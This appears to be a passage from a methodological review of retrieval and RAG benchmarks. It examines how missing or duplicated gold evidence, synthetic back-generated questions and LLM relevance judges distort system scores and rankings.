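Precision is the share of cited items that are gold, and recall is the share of gold items that the model cited. For one question, the gold evidence is a table comparing language models, but a text passage gives the same overall scores. GPT-4.1 cited both. Its recall was 1, but its precision was 1/2 because the passage wasn't in the gold list, so its F1 was 0.67. Its F1 would have been 1 if the passage had counted as evidence.

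When the gold list itself contains copies of a fact, as it does for 46% of the MMDocRAG questions, the score rewards models for citing every copy. Suppose a table and a sentence are both gold and give the same number. A model that cites both has an F1 of 1, while a model that cites only the sentence has a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, even though the sentence fully supports the answer.

Yuan and colleagues corrected both problems. Their version counts a valid citation as correct even if it isn't in the gold list, and it doesn't penalise a model for omitting a gold item if the model's other citations cover the same facts. They then rescored the published outputs of 91 systems.

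| System | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, given images | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given images | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, given images | 10 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 20 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 49 | 16 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini cited about five items per question, while the Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned by MMDocRAG's developers cited two or fewer. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, the correction reversed the order of 238 of 2,080 pairs, or 11.4%. Among the 34 systems above 0.6, it reversed 18.4% of pairs. About 41% of the 238 reversed pairs had original F1 scores less than 0.01 apart. Using the human reviewers' judgments wherever they existed lowered the reversal rate among the 65 systems only from 11.4% to about 10%.

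The 11.4% doesn't directly apply to evaluations with one gold passage per question. Accepting valid citations from outside the gold list, without changing recall, barely changed the ranking (τ = 0.97). Most of the reordering came from no longer requiring models to cite every gold item, a requirement that has no effect when the gold list has only one item. A developer who wants a model to cite all supporting evidence might prefer the original score.

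The gold lists also contained unnecessary items. In a third of the MMDocRAG questions, at least one gold item, such as a caption or title, stated none of the required facts. Unnecessary items were less common in *VL-DocIR* (2026), another benchmark for searching long documents, which reports a human audit of 800 entries that found 17 with an unnecessary page and 20 with incorrect evidence. An unnecessary gold page can make a search look incomplete even when it found everything needed for the answer.

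Checking the items that many systems cite may also be an efficient way to find missing evidence. In the 91 outputs, 30% of the items outside the gold list that at least half of the systems cited were valid, compared with 0.4% of those that fewer than a quarter cited.

### Hiding one copy of a fact

Some tests check the source of a model's answer by covering part of the document and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the covered part. The answer could still have come from the document if the same fact is also on another page.

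Yuan and colleagues tested this with facts that had copies. They gave four models six pages from the document, including the gold page and the page with the copy. For each question that a model had answered correctly, they covered the gold evidence and asked again. They then covered every known instance of the fact and repeated the question.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, gold covered | Still correct, all known instances covered | Correct only until all were covered |
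|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

The last column shows the answers that a test of one location would misclassify. These answers depended on a fact in the document, but covering the gold evidence didn't reveal this. Covering random text of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so losing text in general can't explain the result.

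The samples are small, and two models failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance. The check used facts that seemed to occur only once. Covering such a fact should make the model's answer wrong, but InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 still answered too many of these questions correctly. In most of these cases, the fact also appeared elsewhere in the pages, for instance in a picture. Undetected copies like these would make the percentages in the last column too low.

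The percentages apply only when the pages given to the model include a copy. For about half of the questions with a copy on another page, BM25's first five results contained both the gold page and a copy. If 22% of all questions have such a copy, as in the 208-question sample, and the models answer all questions about equally well, a test that checks only one location would misjudge roughly 5% of correct answers (0.22 × 0.5 × about 0.5).

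Even so, the effect can be serious for methods that act on the result of such a test. EVICT, which Varun Kotte introduced in 2026, covers the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if covering the region doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold region, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers when the fact had a copy and 16% when it had none. ContextCite (2024) repeatedly removes random parts of the input to estimate how much each part influenced the answer. When a fact had copies, the method divided the credit among them, so the gold text received about a third of the influence score it would otherwise have had.

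Covering every instance of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which instance the model read. If the 92% figure appears on both page 7 and page 34, none of these tests can show which page the model used.

### Recording the copies or removing the questions

Yuan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record a set of evidence for each fact, as Cho and Lee's RARE does. For existing benchmarks, they tried to find the copies automatically. Accepting every passage that contained a key word or number found 88% of the pages with copies, but only 25% of the accepted pages actually contained one, because a number such as 41% can appear in many places with different meanings. When a model checked each passage, 68% of the accepted pages were right, but the method found only 55% of the copies, below the researchers' target of 70%. It still improved the masking test considerably, since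 covering the copies it found had 78% of the effect of covering all the annotated ones.

Searching a whole collection this way takes a lot of work. *Defining Page-Centric Visual Document Retrieval and Evaluating Existing Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common compromise, in which developers select candidate pages by search or clustering and then have people or models label only those. As with pooling, a valid page that the selection step misses stays unlabelled.

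Other developers have removed questions that several pages can answer. *REAL-MM-RAG* (2025) used a model to check every query against every page and kept only the queries that the original page alone answers. Single-gold scoring is fair for these queries to the extent that the model's judgments are right. However, the remaining questions no longer represent the documents, because the facts a report repeats are often its main results.

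DocAttriBench, a 2026 benchmark that selects its evidence by covering regions one at a time, may have unintentionally lost questions whose evidence appears more than once. It discards ambiguous cases, including information repeated on a page. Among the MMLongBench-Doc questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without repeated evidence and 37% of those with it. They couldn't check whether the filter caused the difference because they had no record of why each question was dropped.

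In *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a model to look for every page that answered a question. If the model found more than five, it added a distinguishing detail to the question and searched again. People reviewed the results and agreed with 92% of the page labels. Even with the five-page limit, the benchmark's questions that need only one reasoning step average 2.91 valid pages.

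### A higher and a lower estimate

Two other audits suggest very different amounts of missing evidence in benchmarks. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders*, examined two widely used collections of questions and answers from medical websites. The builders of these collections had mostly recorded a doctor's reply as the correct result for the patient's question, without looking for suitable replies to other patients. GPT-4o rejudged the 50 documents that a search system retrieved for each query.

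| Relevant documents per query | MedicalRetrieval | CmedqaRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| In the original labels | 0.81 | 1.42 |
| According to GPT-4o | 9.11 | 19.94 |
| Newly found by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 18.98 |

(The 0.81 is below one presumably because the count covers only the 50 retrieved documents, which don't always include the recorded answer.)

The audit doesn't report how the new labels would change any system's score, but the formula for a perfect ranker gives a rough idea of the effect. If the ranker orders the recorded answer and eight equally good ones at random, its expected reciprocal rank is 0.31. With 19 others, it is 0.18.

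Jiang and colleagues attribute the high numbers to what they call topic intensity, where common diseases and drugs produce many similar questions and answers. One query asks what to do about a cold with a fever. The recorded answer describes influenza and suggests ginger, garlic and winter melon porridge. GPT-4o also accepted replies that recommend antiviral drugs, paracetamol or ibuprofen.

*MRMR* is at the other extreme, with missed-document rates of 2.5% for expert-knowledge questions and 3.3% for questions about which theorem solves a problem. The audit included 120 documents in each group, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. These documents came from the best multimodal system, so the audit doesn't cover relevant documents found only by a text-based system that scored higher on the benchmark as a whole.

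### Why the estimates differ

The results differ partly because the audits use different units. *MRMR* reports a share of documents, Yuan and colleagues report a share of questions, and Jiang and colleagues report a number of documents per question. The share of checked documents that were valid but unlabelled can be calculated for all three audits. On MMDocRAG, 71 of the 3,000 candidates were strict copies outside the gold list.

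| Benchmark | Documents checked | Valid but unlabelled | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMDocRAG | 15 candidates per question | 2.4% | Claude, with a human review |
| MRMR, knowledge | 120 in total | 2.5% | People |
| MRMR, theorems | 120 in total | 3.3% | People |
| MedicalRetrieval | Top 50 per query | 17% | GPT-4o, with a sample checked by people |
| CmedqaRetrieval | Top 50 per query | 38% | GPT-4o, with a sample checked by people |

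MMDocRAG's rate per document is 2.4%, close to the 2.5% that MRMR reports. MMDocRAG's reported figure is 28% because it is the share of questions affected, and each question has 15 candidates.

The medical collections still have rates 5 to 16 times as high as the others. The depth of checking doesn't explain this difference, because relevant documents usually become rarer further down a ranking, so checking 50 results would lower the share of relevant documents.

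Redundancy in the documents is a more likely cause. Thousands of patients ask about colds, and their doctors give similar replies. MRMR's questions are far more specialised, such as diagnosing a disease from a microscope slide. Its developers also merged near-identical theorem descriptions from Wikipedia and added unrelated documents from a large general collection, assuming that few would answer a question. They note that adding more documents from the same expert fields would increase false negatives.

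The audits also differ in what they count as a valid result. Yuan and colleagues require the same fact with the same value. Also accepting loose copies would raise the MMDocRAG rate from 28% of questions to 42%. Jiang and colleagues ask whether a document can answer the query, so two replies with entirely different advice can both be relevant. They told GPT-4o to give the two highest grades only to documents that answer the query correctly, but one reply they list as a missed answer recommends antibiotics even for a viral cold, which most doctors would advise against. For its expert-knowledge questions, *MRMR* removed candidate documents on which the model and the human experts disagreed, between 30% and 60% of them depending on the field. This left fewer borderline documents for an audit to find.

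Differences between human and model judges seem to matter less here. People reviewed 500 of the documents that GPT-4o had newly marked as relevant and agreed on 92%. If the other 8% were all mistakes and both collections had the same error rate, the shares would fall only to about 16% and 35%. However, the review included only documents that GPT-4o had marked as relevant, so it can't show how many relevant ones GPT-4o missed. It also didn't cover the recorded answers that GPT-4o rejected, about a third of the originals.

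A separate benchmark by Jiang and colleagues supports the high estimate. Its queries come from the logs of a medical service, and a document counts as relevant only if three language models all label it relevant. The average query still has 8.43 relevant documents. A clinical expert who checked 5,000 query-document pairs agreed with 93.3% of the labels.

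## Benchmarks whose questions were written by a language model

When a language model writes a benchmark's questions, the scores may be wrong because labels are missing or because the questions are easier or harder than the ones real users ask. Recent work has mostly focused on the labels. EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which has 500 questions about an invented company, uses an unusually elaborate procedure for correcting its labels.

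### Correcting the gold sets in EnterpriseRAG-Bench

Sun and colleagues generated more questions than they needed and ran three search systems on them: BM25, a dense retriever, and a *bash agent*, which is a language model that explores the files with command-line tools such as grep. They pooled the returned documents with the gold documents. Three LLM judges then labeled each document "required" if it was essential to the answer, "valid" if it was relevant but not necessary, or "invalid" if it did not help.

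The rules favour the original labels:

- A gold document stays required unless a majority of the judges call it invalid.
- Any other document becomes required only if a strict majority votes for it.
- If any single run of the judging agrees with the original gold set, the procedure stops and keeps that set.

This protects the gold set from a careless judge, but it also makes missing documents harder to add. Suppose a second document belongs in the gold set, and each of three judges independently recognises this 80% of the time. A majority vote would add the document in 90% of cases. If a single judge who misses it can block the correction, it would be added in only 51%. The two figures would be closer if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

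The definition of "required" is a bigger problem. When two documents both answer a question, neither is essential, because a reader could use the other. A judge who applies the definition strictly would therefore label the second document valid, which would keep it out of the gold set. A system that returns only this document would have a recall of zero for the question, even though the document is valid. Labeling both documents required wouldn't solve the problem, because a system that found only one would have a recall of 0.5 despite having everything it needs. The equivalent evidence sets that Yuan and colleagues use avoid this by accepting either document.

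### The questions that survived

Sun and colleagues then discarded every question whose labels the procedure had corrected and drew the final 500 from the rest. They explain that some question types must have exactly one gold document, so a question of that type is unusable if it has two. Discarding these questions probably removed many false misses. It also limited the benchmark to questions for which the search systems and judges produced no corrections to the gold set.

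The remaining questions are a biased sample, as they are in REAL-MM-RAG, which also removed questions with several valid pages. Questions about a decision that appears in a chat, a ticket and a wiki page are more likely to drop out than questions about a detail recorded only once. Sun and colleagues don't report how many questions they discarded, which would have been a useful estimate of how often a back-generated question starts out with the wrong gold set.

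The synthetic documents may also repeat one another more, or less, than real ones. When the researchers gave a model only an overview of the company and asked it for 100 documents, a judge found a very close match for more than 40 of them. They reduced the repetition by dividing the subject matter into topics of at most 500 documents and showing the model the file names already used within a topic.

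The pool and the paper's reported baselines also use the same three kinds of system: BM25, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model and a bash agent. If BM25 found a second gold document and the judges recognised it, the question is no longer in the benchmark, so BM25 can't lose credit on it. A new kind of search system could still lose credit for finding a second gold document, because nobody checked its results before choosing the questions. This is an unusual form of pooling bias, since the developers used the pool to decide which questions to keep instead of adding labels to them. To estimate the size of the bias, they could repeat the procedure without one of the three systems and count how many of the discarded questions would have stayed.

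The leaderboard scores every system against the gold set of the first release. New submissions don't change the labels, and corrections appear only in a later version. This keeps the scores comparable, but until then a system that finds a better document gets no credit for it. The leaderboard grades answers instead of retrieved documents, so a valid answer from an unlabelled document can still earn full credit. A correct answer scores the share of the required facts it contains, and an incorrect answer scores zero. But the reference answer comes from the gold documents, so a system can lose credit if it relies on another document that corrects or updates them.

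The top three scores on the leaderboard that Sun and colleagues maintain for version 1.0 are 72.4%, 68.2% and 61.0%. The leading system is a product of Onyx, the company that built the benchmark. That doesn't show that the labels favour it, but its lead of 4.2 points is only 21 questions, so an independent check of the labels would be worthwhile.

### Correct answers without the gold document

The published results give some indication of how many false misses remain. The table covers two types of question with exactly one gold document each. For the "semantic" type, the prompt called for roundabout phrasing that shares few words with the document.

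| System | Basic (175): correct answers | Basic: gold document found | Semantic (125): correct answers | Semantic: gold document found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.4% | 77.7% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Dense retriever | 50.3% | 48.6% | 32.8% | 24.8% |
| Bash agent | 65.7% | 61.7% | 42.4% | 29.6% |

If a system answers more questions correctly than it finds gold documents for, it must have answered some correctly without the gold document. The bash agent did so on at least 16 of the semantic questions, the dense retriever on at least 10 and BM25 on at least 2. The true numbers could be higher, because a system can find the gold document and still answer wrongly.

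Some of these answers probably came from other documents that contain the same fact, and Sun and colleagues name overlapping facts as one reason why correctness can exceed recall. The judge may also have contributed, because it accepts any answer that broadly agrees with the reference, and the agent may have read a gold document without including it in its list. The model is less likely to have learned the answers in training, because the company doesn't exist. Knowledge from training matters a lot on other benchmarks. For example, GPT-5 Mini answered 73.7% of Cho and Lee's Wikipedia questions correctly without any documents.

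On semantic questions, BM25 leads the bash agent by 13.6 points in the share of gold documents found, but by only 2.4 points in the share of correct answers. The leads differ partly because BM25 always returns ten documents, while the agent usually selects fewer and so has fewer chances to include the gold one. BM25's lead over the dense retriever shrinks less, from 18.4 points to 12.

### Adding repeated facts to the gold set

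RARE, which Cho and Lee presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, keeps questions that several passages can answer and adds those passages to the gold set. Cho and Lee look for information repeated across passages before they generate any questions.

1. From each chunk of text, they select up to three facts that are clear and specific enough to ask about.
2. They turn each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare it with the facts from all other chunks. They keep every pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. This threshold is deliberately low, to avoid missing repeats.
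3. A language model decides whether the two facts in each pair are the same. "The patent was filed in 2023" and "The patent was granted in 2023" are not.
4. For each fact that a question requires, the gold set accepts the original chunk and every chunk with an equivalent fact.

The financial collection, which has the most repeats, contains the annual reports of six technology companies. One of its questions is who is responsible for internal control over financial reporting. American companies routinely state in their annual reports that management is responsible. The question doesn't mention a company, so it would make little sense to count only the report it was written from as correct.

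Tracking the repeats cost about $97 of the $660 total for all four collections, while generating and filtering the questions cost $460. But each collection has only 3,000 to 4,000 chunks, and the number of pairs a model must check grows with the amount of repetition.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the strongest of the nine search systems tested. A system succeeds on a question only if its first ten results contain every fact the question requires. Any valid copy of a fact counts.

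| Collection | Selected facts with a copy elsewhere | Success, one fact required | Success, four facts required | Success, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 63.2% | 90.1% | 8.5% | 47.4% |
| Patents | 49.7% | 94.5% | 27.9% | 63.1% |
| US Code | 25.1% | 85.7% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 100% | 66.4% | 88.7% |

The scores on the three specialised collections are much lower than on Wikipedia, even though known copies count as correct. False misses are therefore unlikely to be the main reason search does badly on such documents. Cho and Lee attribute the low scores to passages that look alike but state different facts. Of the three collections, the US Code has the most similar passages and the lowest score, but a different collection has the most repeated facts. Cho and Lee suggest that repetition can help, because it gives a system more than one chance to find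 each fact. With only three specialised collections, the evidence for these explanations is weak.

RARE doesn't measure how much single-gold scoring would have lowered these scores. Cho and Lee compare different collections under the same kind of labels, but they don't rescore the same search results with only the original passages accepted as correct. Yuan and colleagues did this in their audit of long PDF files.

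The new gold sets may also have errors. Eight researchers checked 480 of the model's decisions about which facts and questions to keep, and found 75% of the decisions about facts and 70% of those about questions correct. They didn't check its decisions about whether two facts are equivalent. If the model overlooked a copy, there is still a false miss, and if it wrongly matched a pair, a useless passage gets credit.

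### Scoring only the passage behind the question

An earlier experiment in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of single-gold scoring on back-generated questions. The researchers drew 1,000 passages at random from MS MARCO, removed those that made little sense on their own, and had T5 and GPT-4 write queries from the rest. Professional assessors then kept 31 of 97 queries, rejecting those that looked unreasonable or had too many or too few relevant passages.

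The TREC 2023 deep learning track included the 31 synthetic queries along with 51 real ones. Human assessors judged the top ten results of every run for all 82 queries. Their judgments made it possible to rank 31 systems on the real queries and compare that ranking with three based on the synthetic queries.

| Labels for the synthetic queries | Kendall's τ with the ranking on real queries | Approximate number of pairs in opposite order, out of 465 |
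|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 0.815 | 43 |
| GPT-4 judgments | 0.857 | 33 |
| Only the passage behind the query | 0.157 | 196 |

With human labels, the synthetic queries produced much the same ranking of systems as real queries did. When only the original passage counted as relevant, 42% of system pairs changed order, close to the 50% expected from a random ranking. The queries were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference.

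The result is extreme partly because each query has many valid passages. Assessors gave the highest relevance grade to an average of about 19 passages per synthetic query. A perfect system that ranked all 19 first in random order would have an expected nDCG at 10 of only 0.24 under single-gold scoring. Questions about a company's files may have far fewer valid passages.

Chance is another factor, since each score depends on the positions of just 31 passages. Yan and colleagues, who also simulated one label per query, almost always found a much higher τ, but they used 50 queries and compared rankings on the same queries. The experiment can't separate the effect of chance from a bias towards systems that find the particular passage a query was written from. Using more queries would reduce the effect of chance but not the bias.

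The good results with full labels also depended on human work. *STCALIR* (2026), which describes a test collection for Algerian law, points out that assessors still had to filter out low-quality queries. A developer who skips this step can't assume the same level of agreement.

### The effect of GPT-4's labels

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used the same TREC data to examine whether synthetic queries and labels favour systems built on similar language models. According to *STCALIR*, the rankings in that study still agreed fairly well with those from human data, with τ between 0.72 and 0.91.

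To separate the possible causes, the researchers fitted a *linear mixed-effects model* to 5,740 scores. This is a regression that allows each system to have its own general level of performance. In simplified form,

score = system's own level + type of system + GPT-4 labels + (GPT-4 labels × type of system) + features of the query and documents

The term in brackets measures whether GPT-4's labels raise the scores of one type of system more than those of the reference type, traditional systems such as BM25.

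| Estimated effect | nDCG | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels instead of human labels | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| Further change for systems using GPT | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |
| Further change for systems using T5 | +0.008 (not significant) | −0.001 (not significant) |
| Further change for systems using both | +0.003 (not significant) | −0.027 |
| Query written by GPT-4, with human labels | +0.059 | +0.030 |

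Rahmani and colleagues correctly conclude that systems based on language models receive higher scores from synthetic labels, but the table suggests that all kinds of systems do. The evidence for this general increase is much stronger than the evidence that synthetic labels favour systems based on language models. The additional advantage for GPT systems is small and statistically significant on only one of the two measures, and systems that combine GPT with T5 gained less than traditional ones on that measure.

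The size of the shift is uncertain because the effect of GPT-4's labels also depends on query and document length. The researchers don't mention centring these variables. If they didn't centre them, 0.207 is the estimated gain for a query and documents of zero length, not the average gain.

The last row is the most relevant to back-generated questions because its labels came from humans. It suggests that queries written by GPT-4 are somewhat easier than the others. However, there were only 18 of them, and the statistical model accounts for differences between individual queries only through a few measured features, so a handful of easy queries could produce much of the effect.

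### How easy the questions are

Other comparisons also suggest that synthetic questions are easier. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested complete RAG systems on four sets of about 100 human-written questions each and on synthetic questions about the same documents. The systems consistently did worse on the human-written questions. One of these was how many state parks Virginia has, and its reference answer gives both the original six and the 38 that existed by 2016. A synthetic question about the same collection was which award Ethan Peck won at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival.

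Synthetic questions also generally took less evidence to answer than human ones. The first passage the search returned was usually enough for a synthetic question, since a question written from one passage tends to be answerable from one passage. On most sets of human questions, systems given only one passage did clearly worse than those given more.

van Elburg and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between synthetic and human questions when they ranked four search settings, but often little or none when they ranked five language models. With four settings, a single swapped pair changes τ by 0.33, so the exact values mean little. The researchers suspect that the synthetic reference answers favour the style of certain models, and that the two kinds of question set different tasks.

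A model's choice of words may also make a question easier. Retrieval worsened more when Ma and colleagues deleted specialist terms that a searcher would probably not know yet (standardised effect −0.47) than when they deleted random terms (−0.34).

The largest gap in scores comes from a university chatbot in Warsaw. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know and collected 322 different questions from 89 people. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. One student wrote "Session end date?", while the model might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

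Only 165 of the students' questions had a single fixed source in the collection. The other 157, or 49%, required personal or live information or were too ambiguous to match to one document. A back-generated set contains no such questions because each question is written from a document, so it can't be used to test whether a chatbot refuses, asks for clarification or refers the student to a person when it should.

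For the 165 questions with a source, the table shows how often that source was among the first five results.

| System | Synthetic questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense retrieval (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Dense retrieval with BM25 (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| The same five pages for every question | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

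The hit rates were 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions. The larger number of synthetic questions doesn't explain the gap, because in 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, the system with BM25 never scored below 0.824.

Dense retrieval with BM25 added scored best on synthetic questions but fell behind plain dense retrieval on student questions. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as an inversion of the ranking, but the gap on student questions is only three questions, the same as the gap between the two dense systems, which share an embedding model. It is safer to conclude that adding BM25 brought no visible benefit to students and made the search slower.

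The last row is more surprising. Returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question, worked as well as any of the search systems. The academic calendar alone was the source for a quarter of the 165 questions. (This simple method has the advantage of hindsight, because the same questions determined which pages were the most requested.)

Harder questions may not explain the whole drop in hit rates. The students' questions also had only one accepted source each, chosen by one of two annotators. The date the examination session ends might appear on several pages, so false misses may have lowered these scores too. The survey may also have encouraged unusually short questions, since respondents had no reason to explain what they wanted.

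### Two errors in opposite directions

Developers usually want to know how well a system will do on users' questions. Let *e* be the difference between its true hit rates on the synthetic questions and on users' questions, so that *e* is positive when the synthetic ones are easier. Let *u* again be the share of synthetic questions that are false misses. If the gold passages themselves are correct, then

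reported score − true hit rate on users' questions = *e* − *u*

The result can be positive, negative or zero. The following examples use invented numbers for a system whose true success rate on users' questions is 70%.

| Documents | Effect of easier questions | Effect of false misses | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | +15 points | −2 points | 83% |
| Company files | +15 points | −15 points | 70% |
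| Annual reports | +5 points | −20 points | 55% |

The score for the company files is an accurate forecast for users only because two errors happen to cancel. If the developer adds the missing gold passages, the reported score rises to 85%, which is correct for the synthetic questions but 15 points too high as a forecast for users. Adding the passages doesn't make the questions realistic, but it is still worthwhile because it stops the developer from mistaking right results for failures.

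The score reported in the Warsaw study was probably too high. The dense system on Qdrant scored 0.849 on synthetic questions and 0.545 on student questions. Its true hit rate on the student questions would reach 0.849 only if about two thirds of its failures were false misses. That seems unlikely for a small collection of faculty pages whose annotators knew the contents well.

Synthetic questions can also be harder than real ones, which makes *e* negative. Sun and colleagues avoided shared words in their semantic questions, and some of Cho and Lee's questions combine four separate facts. One asks about Meta's method of matching accounts, a change to a mobile operating system, several privacy laws and a decision by the European Commission. Few users would ask about all of these in a single sentence. On such questions, both errors lower the reported score.

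Errors that cancel in one system's score can still distort a comparison. The reported difference between systems B and A is their true difference on users' questions plus

(*e*<sub>B</sub> − *e*<sub>A</sub>) − (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>A</sub>)

If B is a keyword search and A is a dense retriever, B has a larger *e* and a smaller *u* than A when questions borrow words from their gold passages. Both differences favour keyword search, even if either system's reported score happens to be accurate.

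## Letting a language model judge the unlabelled results

Even a few search systems together can return more unlabelled passages than people have time to read. A language model can read them for about a tenth of a cent each, at the prices Nelson and colleagues paid. Their procedure, which they call pooled LLM evaluation, has five steps.

1. Run every system on every question and keep its top results, for instance the first 100.
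2. Pool the results for each question.
3. Show an LLM judge one question and one passage at a time, and store the grade it gives.
4. Score all systems with the stored grades.
5. When a new system arrives, judge only the passages that no earlier system returned, then score every system again.

This pool, unlike a TREC pool, grows with each new system, so all the top results get judged. The older systems then need to be rescored, because the added labels can change their recall and nDCG.

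On the glucose question, the judge would read all five returned documents. If it recognised the second one as an answer, the question would count as a success instead of scoring zero. The number of false misses would then depend on the judge's accuracy, and the judge could also introduce a new kind of error by giving credit to a useless passage.

### Filling gaps in TREC judgments

In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) deleted between 10% and 90% of the relevant documents' labels from three TREC collections and had GPT-3.5 grade those documents from 0 to 3. With 90% of those labels deleted, treating the unlabelled documents as not relevant gave a ranking of systems whose τ with the original ranking was only 0.51 to 0.72. Using GPT-3.5's labels instead raised τ to between 0.92 and 0.93.

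Real gaps are harder to fill than those in Upadhyay and colleagues' test, which deleted only documents with a grade of at least 1 ("related"). The model never had to reject a document that had nothing to do with the query, so a judge that called almost everything relevant might also have done well.

Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, used a more realistic test. They left out one system at a time, removed the labels of all documents that only this system had found, relevant or not, and had a model replace them. The more labels GPT-3.5 had to replace for a system, the further that system ended up from its proper rank. GPT-3.5 grades more generously than people do, so a system with many replaced labels gets many generous grades while its competitors keep their human ones.

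Abbasiantaeb and colleagues advise regrading the whole pool with GPT-3.5 when a new system has many unjudged results. Its labels for the whole pool agreed poorly with people's (κ of about 0.24) but ranked the systems much as people's labels did, with τ at 0.86 on one collection and 0.90 on the other. A small Llama model, by contrast, kept systems left out of the pool near their proper rank, however many of their results were unjudged. They attribute this to Llama's better agreement with people, but the version in this test had a κ of at most 0.06, so the reason is unclear.

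### Eleven systems on four benchmarks

Nelson and colleagues tested the full procedure on FiQA (financial questions), TREC-COVID (the COVID-19 search task), NQ (questions typed into Google) and FinRAGBench-V (financial documents with tables and charts). The 11 systems were BM25, five dense retrievers, and five hybrids that each combined one of those retrievers with BM25. GPT-4.1 graded each system's top 100 results as not relevant, partially relevant or fully relevant. Because the systems often returned the same passages, this took about 650,000 judgments instead of 1.9 million.

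The table compares the results with those from the published human labels. Spearman's ρ, like Kendall's τ, is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| | FiQA | TREC-COVID | NQ | FinRAGBench-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 648 | 50 | 500 | 536 |
| Relevant documents per question, human labels | 2.6 | Many | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Spearman's ρ, nDCG at 10 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Pairs of systems in the same order, out of 55 | 49 | 43 | 50 | 49 |
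| Average change in nDCG at 10 | +51% | +0.1% | +17% | +43% |
| Average change in recall at 100 | −39% | +161% | −37% | −17% |

On three benchmarks, GPT-4.1 marked many unlabelled documents as relevant. More of each system's top results then earned credit, which raised nDCG, but the total number of relevant documents also grew, which lowered recall. On TREC-COVID, people had already marked so many documents as relevant that a system's top 100 could include only a small share of them. GPT-4.1 judged only the pooled documents, so the total was smaller and recall rose.

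Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements about order to chance. They resampled the questions 10,000 times and found that GPT-4.1 reversed only 7 of 220 pairs that the human labels ordered consistently. They therefore claim that the method preserves 97% of orderings. This criterion is generous because it does not count a reversal if the human labels also reverse the pair in more than 5% of the samples.

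The change in scores also differed between systems. On NQ, GPT-4.1's labels raised BM25's nDCG by 46% and that of one dense retriever by only 2%. BM25 may have found more unlabelled answers, or GPT-4.1 may have been too easily satisfied by passages that repeat the question's words. (A low starting score also makes a percentage look larger.)

A judge's high agreement with sparse human labels is hard to interpret. NQ and FinRAGBench-V have about one labelled document per question, so their labels have the same gaps that the judge is supposed to fill. If missing labels had put the systems in the wrong order, a good judge would correct the order, and its correlation with the human labels would be lower. A ρ of 0.95 on NQ shows that the two sets of labels rank the systems similarly, but both rankings could be wrong.

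TREC-COVID is the best test of the four because people judged so many of its documents, and it has the lowest correlation. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the difference between a general-purpose model and specialist assessors. Gaps in the human labels could also contribute, since the embedding models may return documents that nobody judged in 2020.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also regraded the whole TREC-COVID pool. It and GPT-4.1 gave different grades to 27% of the documents, but their rankings of the systems correlated at ρ = 0.89, well above the 0.69 between GPT-4.1 and people. Two models may share errors that people don't make, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent human assessor.

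### Leaving out one family of systems

Nelson and colleagues ran the leave-out-uniques test on six families of systems, one for each embedding model and one for BM25, to find out how much a closed pool would have lowered a new system's score.

| Benchmark | Pairs of systems that swapped | Largest loss in nDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 8 | 0.033 |
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FinRAGBench-V | 1 | 0.012 |
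| NQ | 0 | 0.008 |

A loss of 0.055 is enough to reverse a close comparison, and the test may understate how much an unusual system would lose. For example, five of the 11 systems are hybrids that include BM25's results, so most of BM25's top results probably stay in the pool when BM25 is left out.

Nelson and colleagues report that judging the new documents removed all 19 swaps. This result was guaranteed, because they counted the swaps against the ranking from GPT-4.1's full set of labels, and judging the new documents restores that set. The experiment shows that closed pools can misplace a new system, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4.1 places it correctly.

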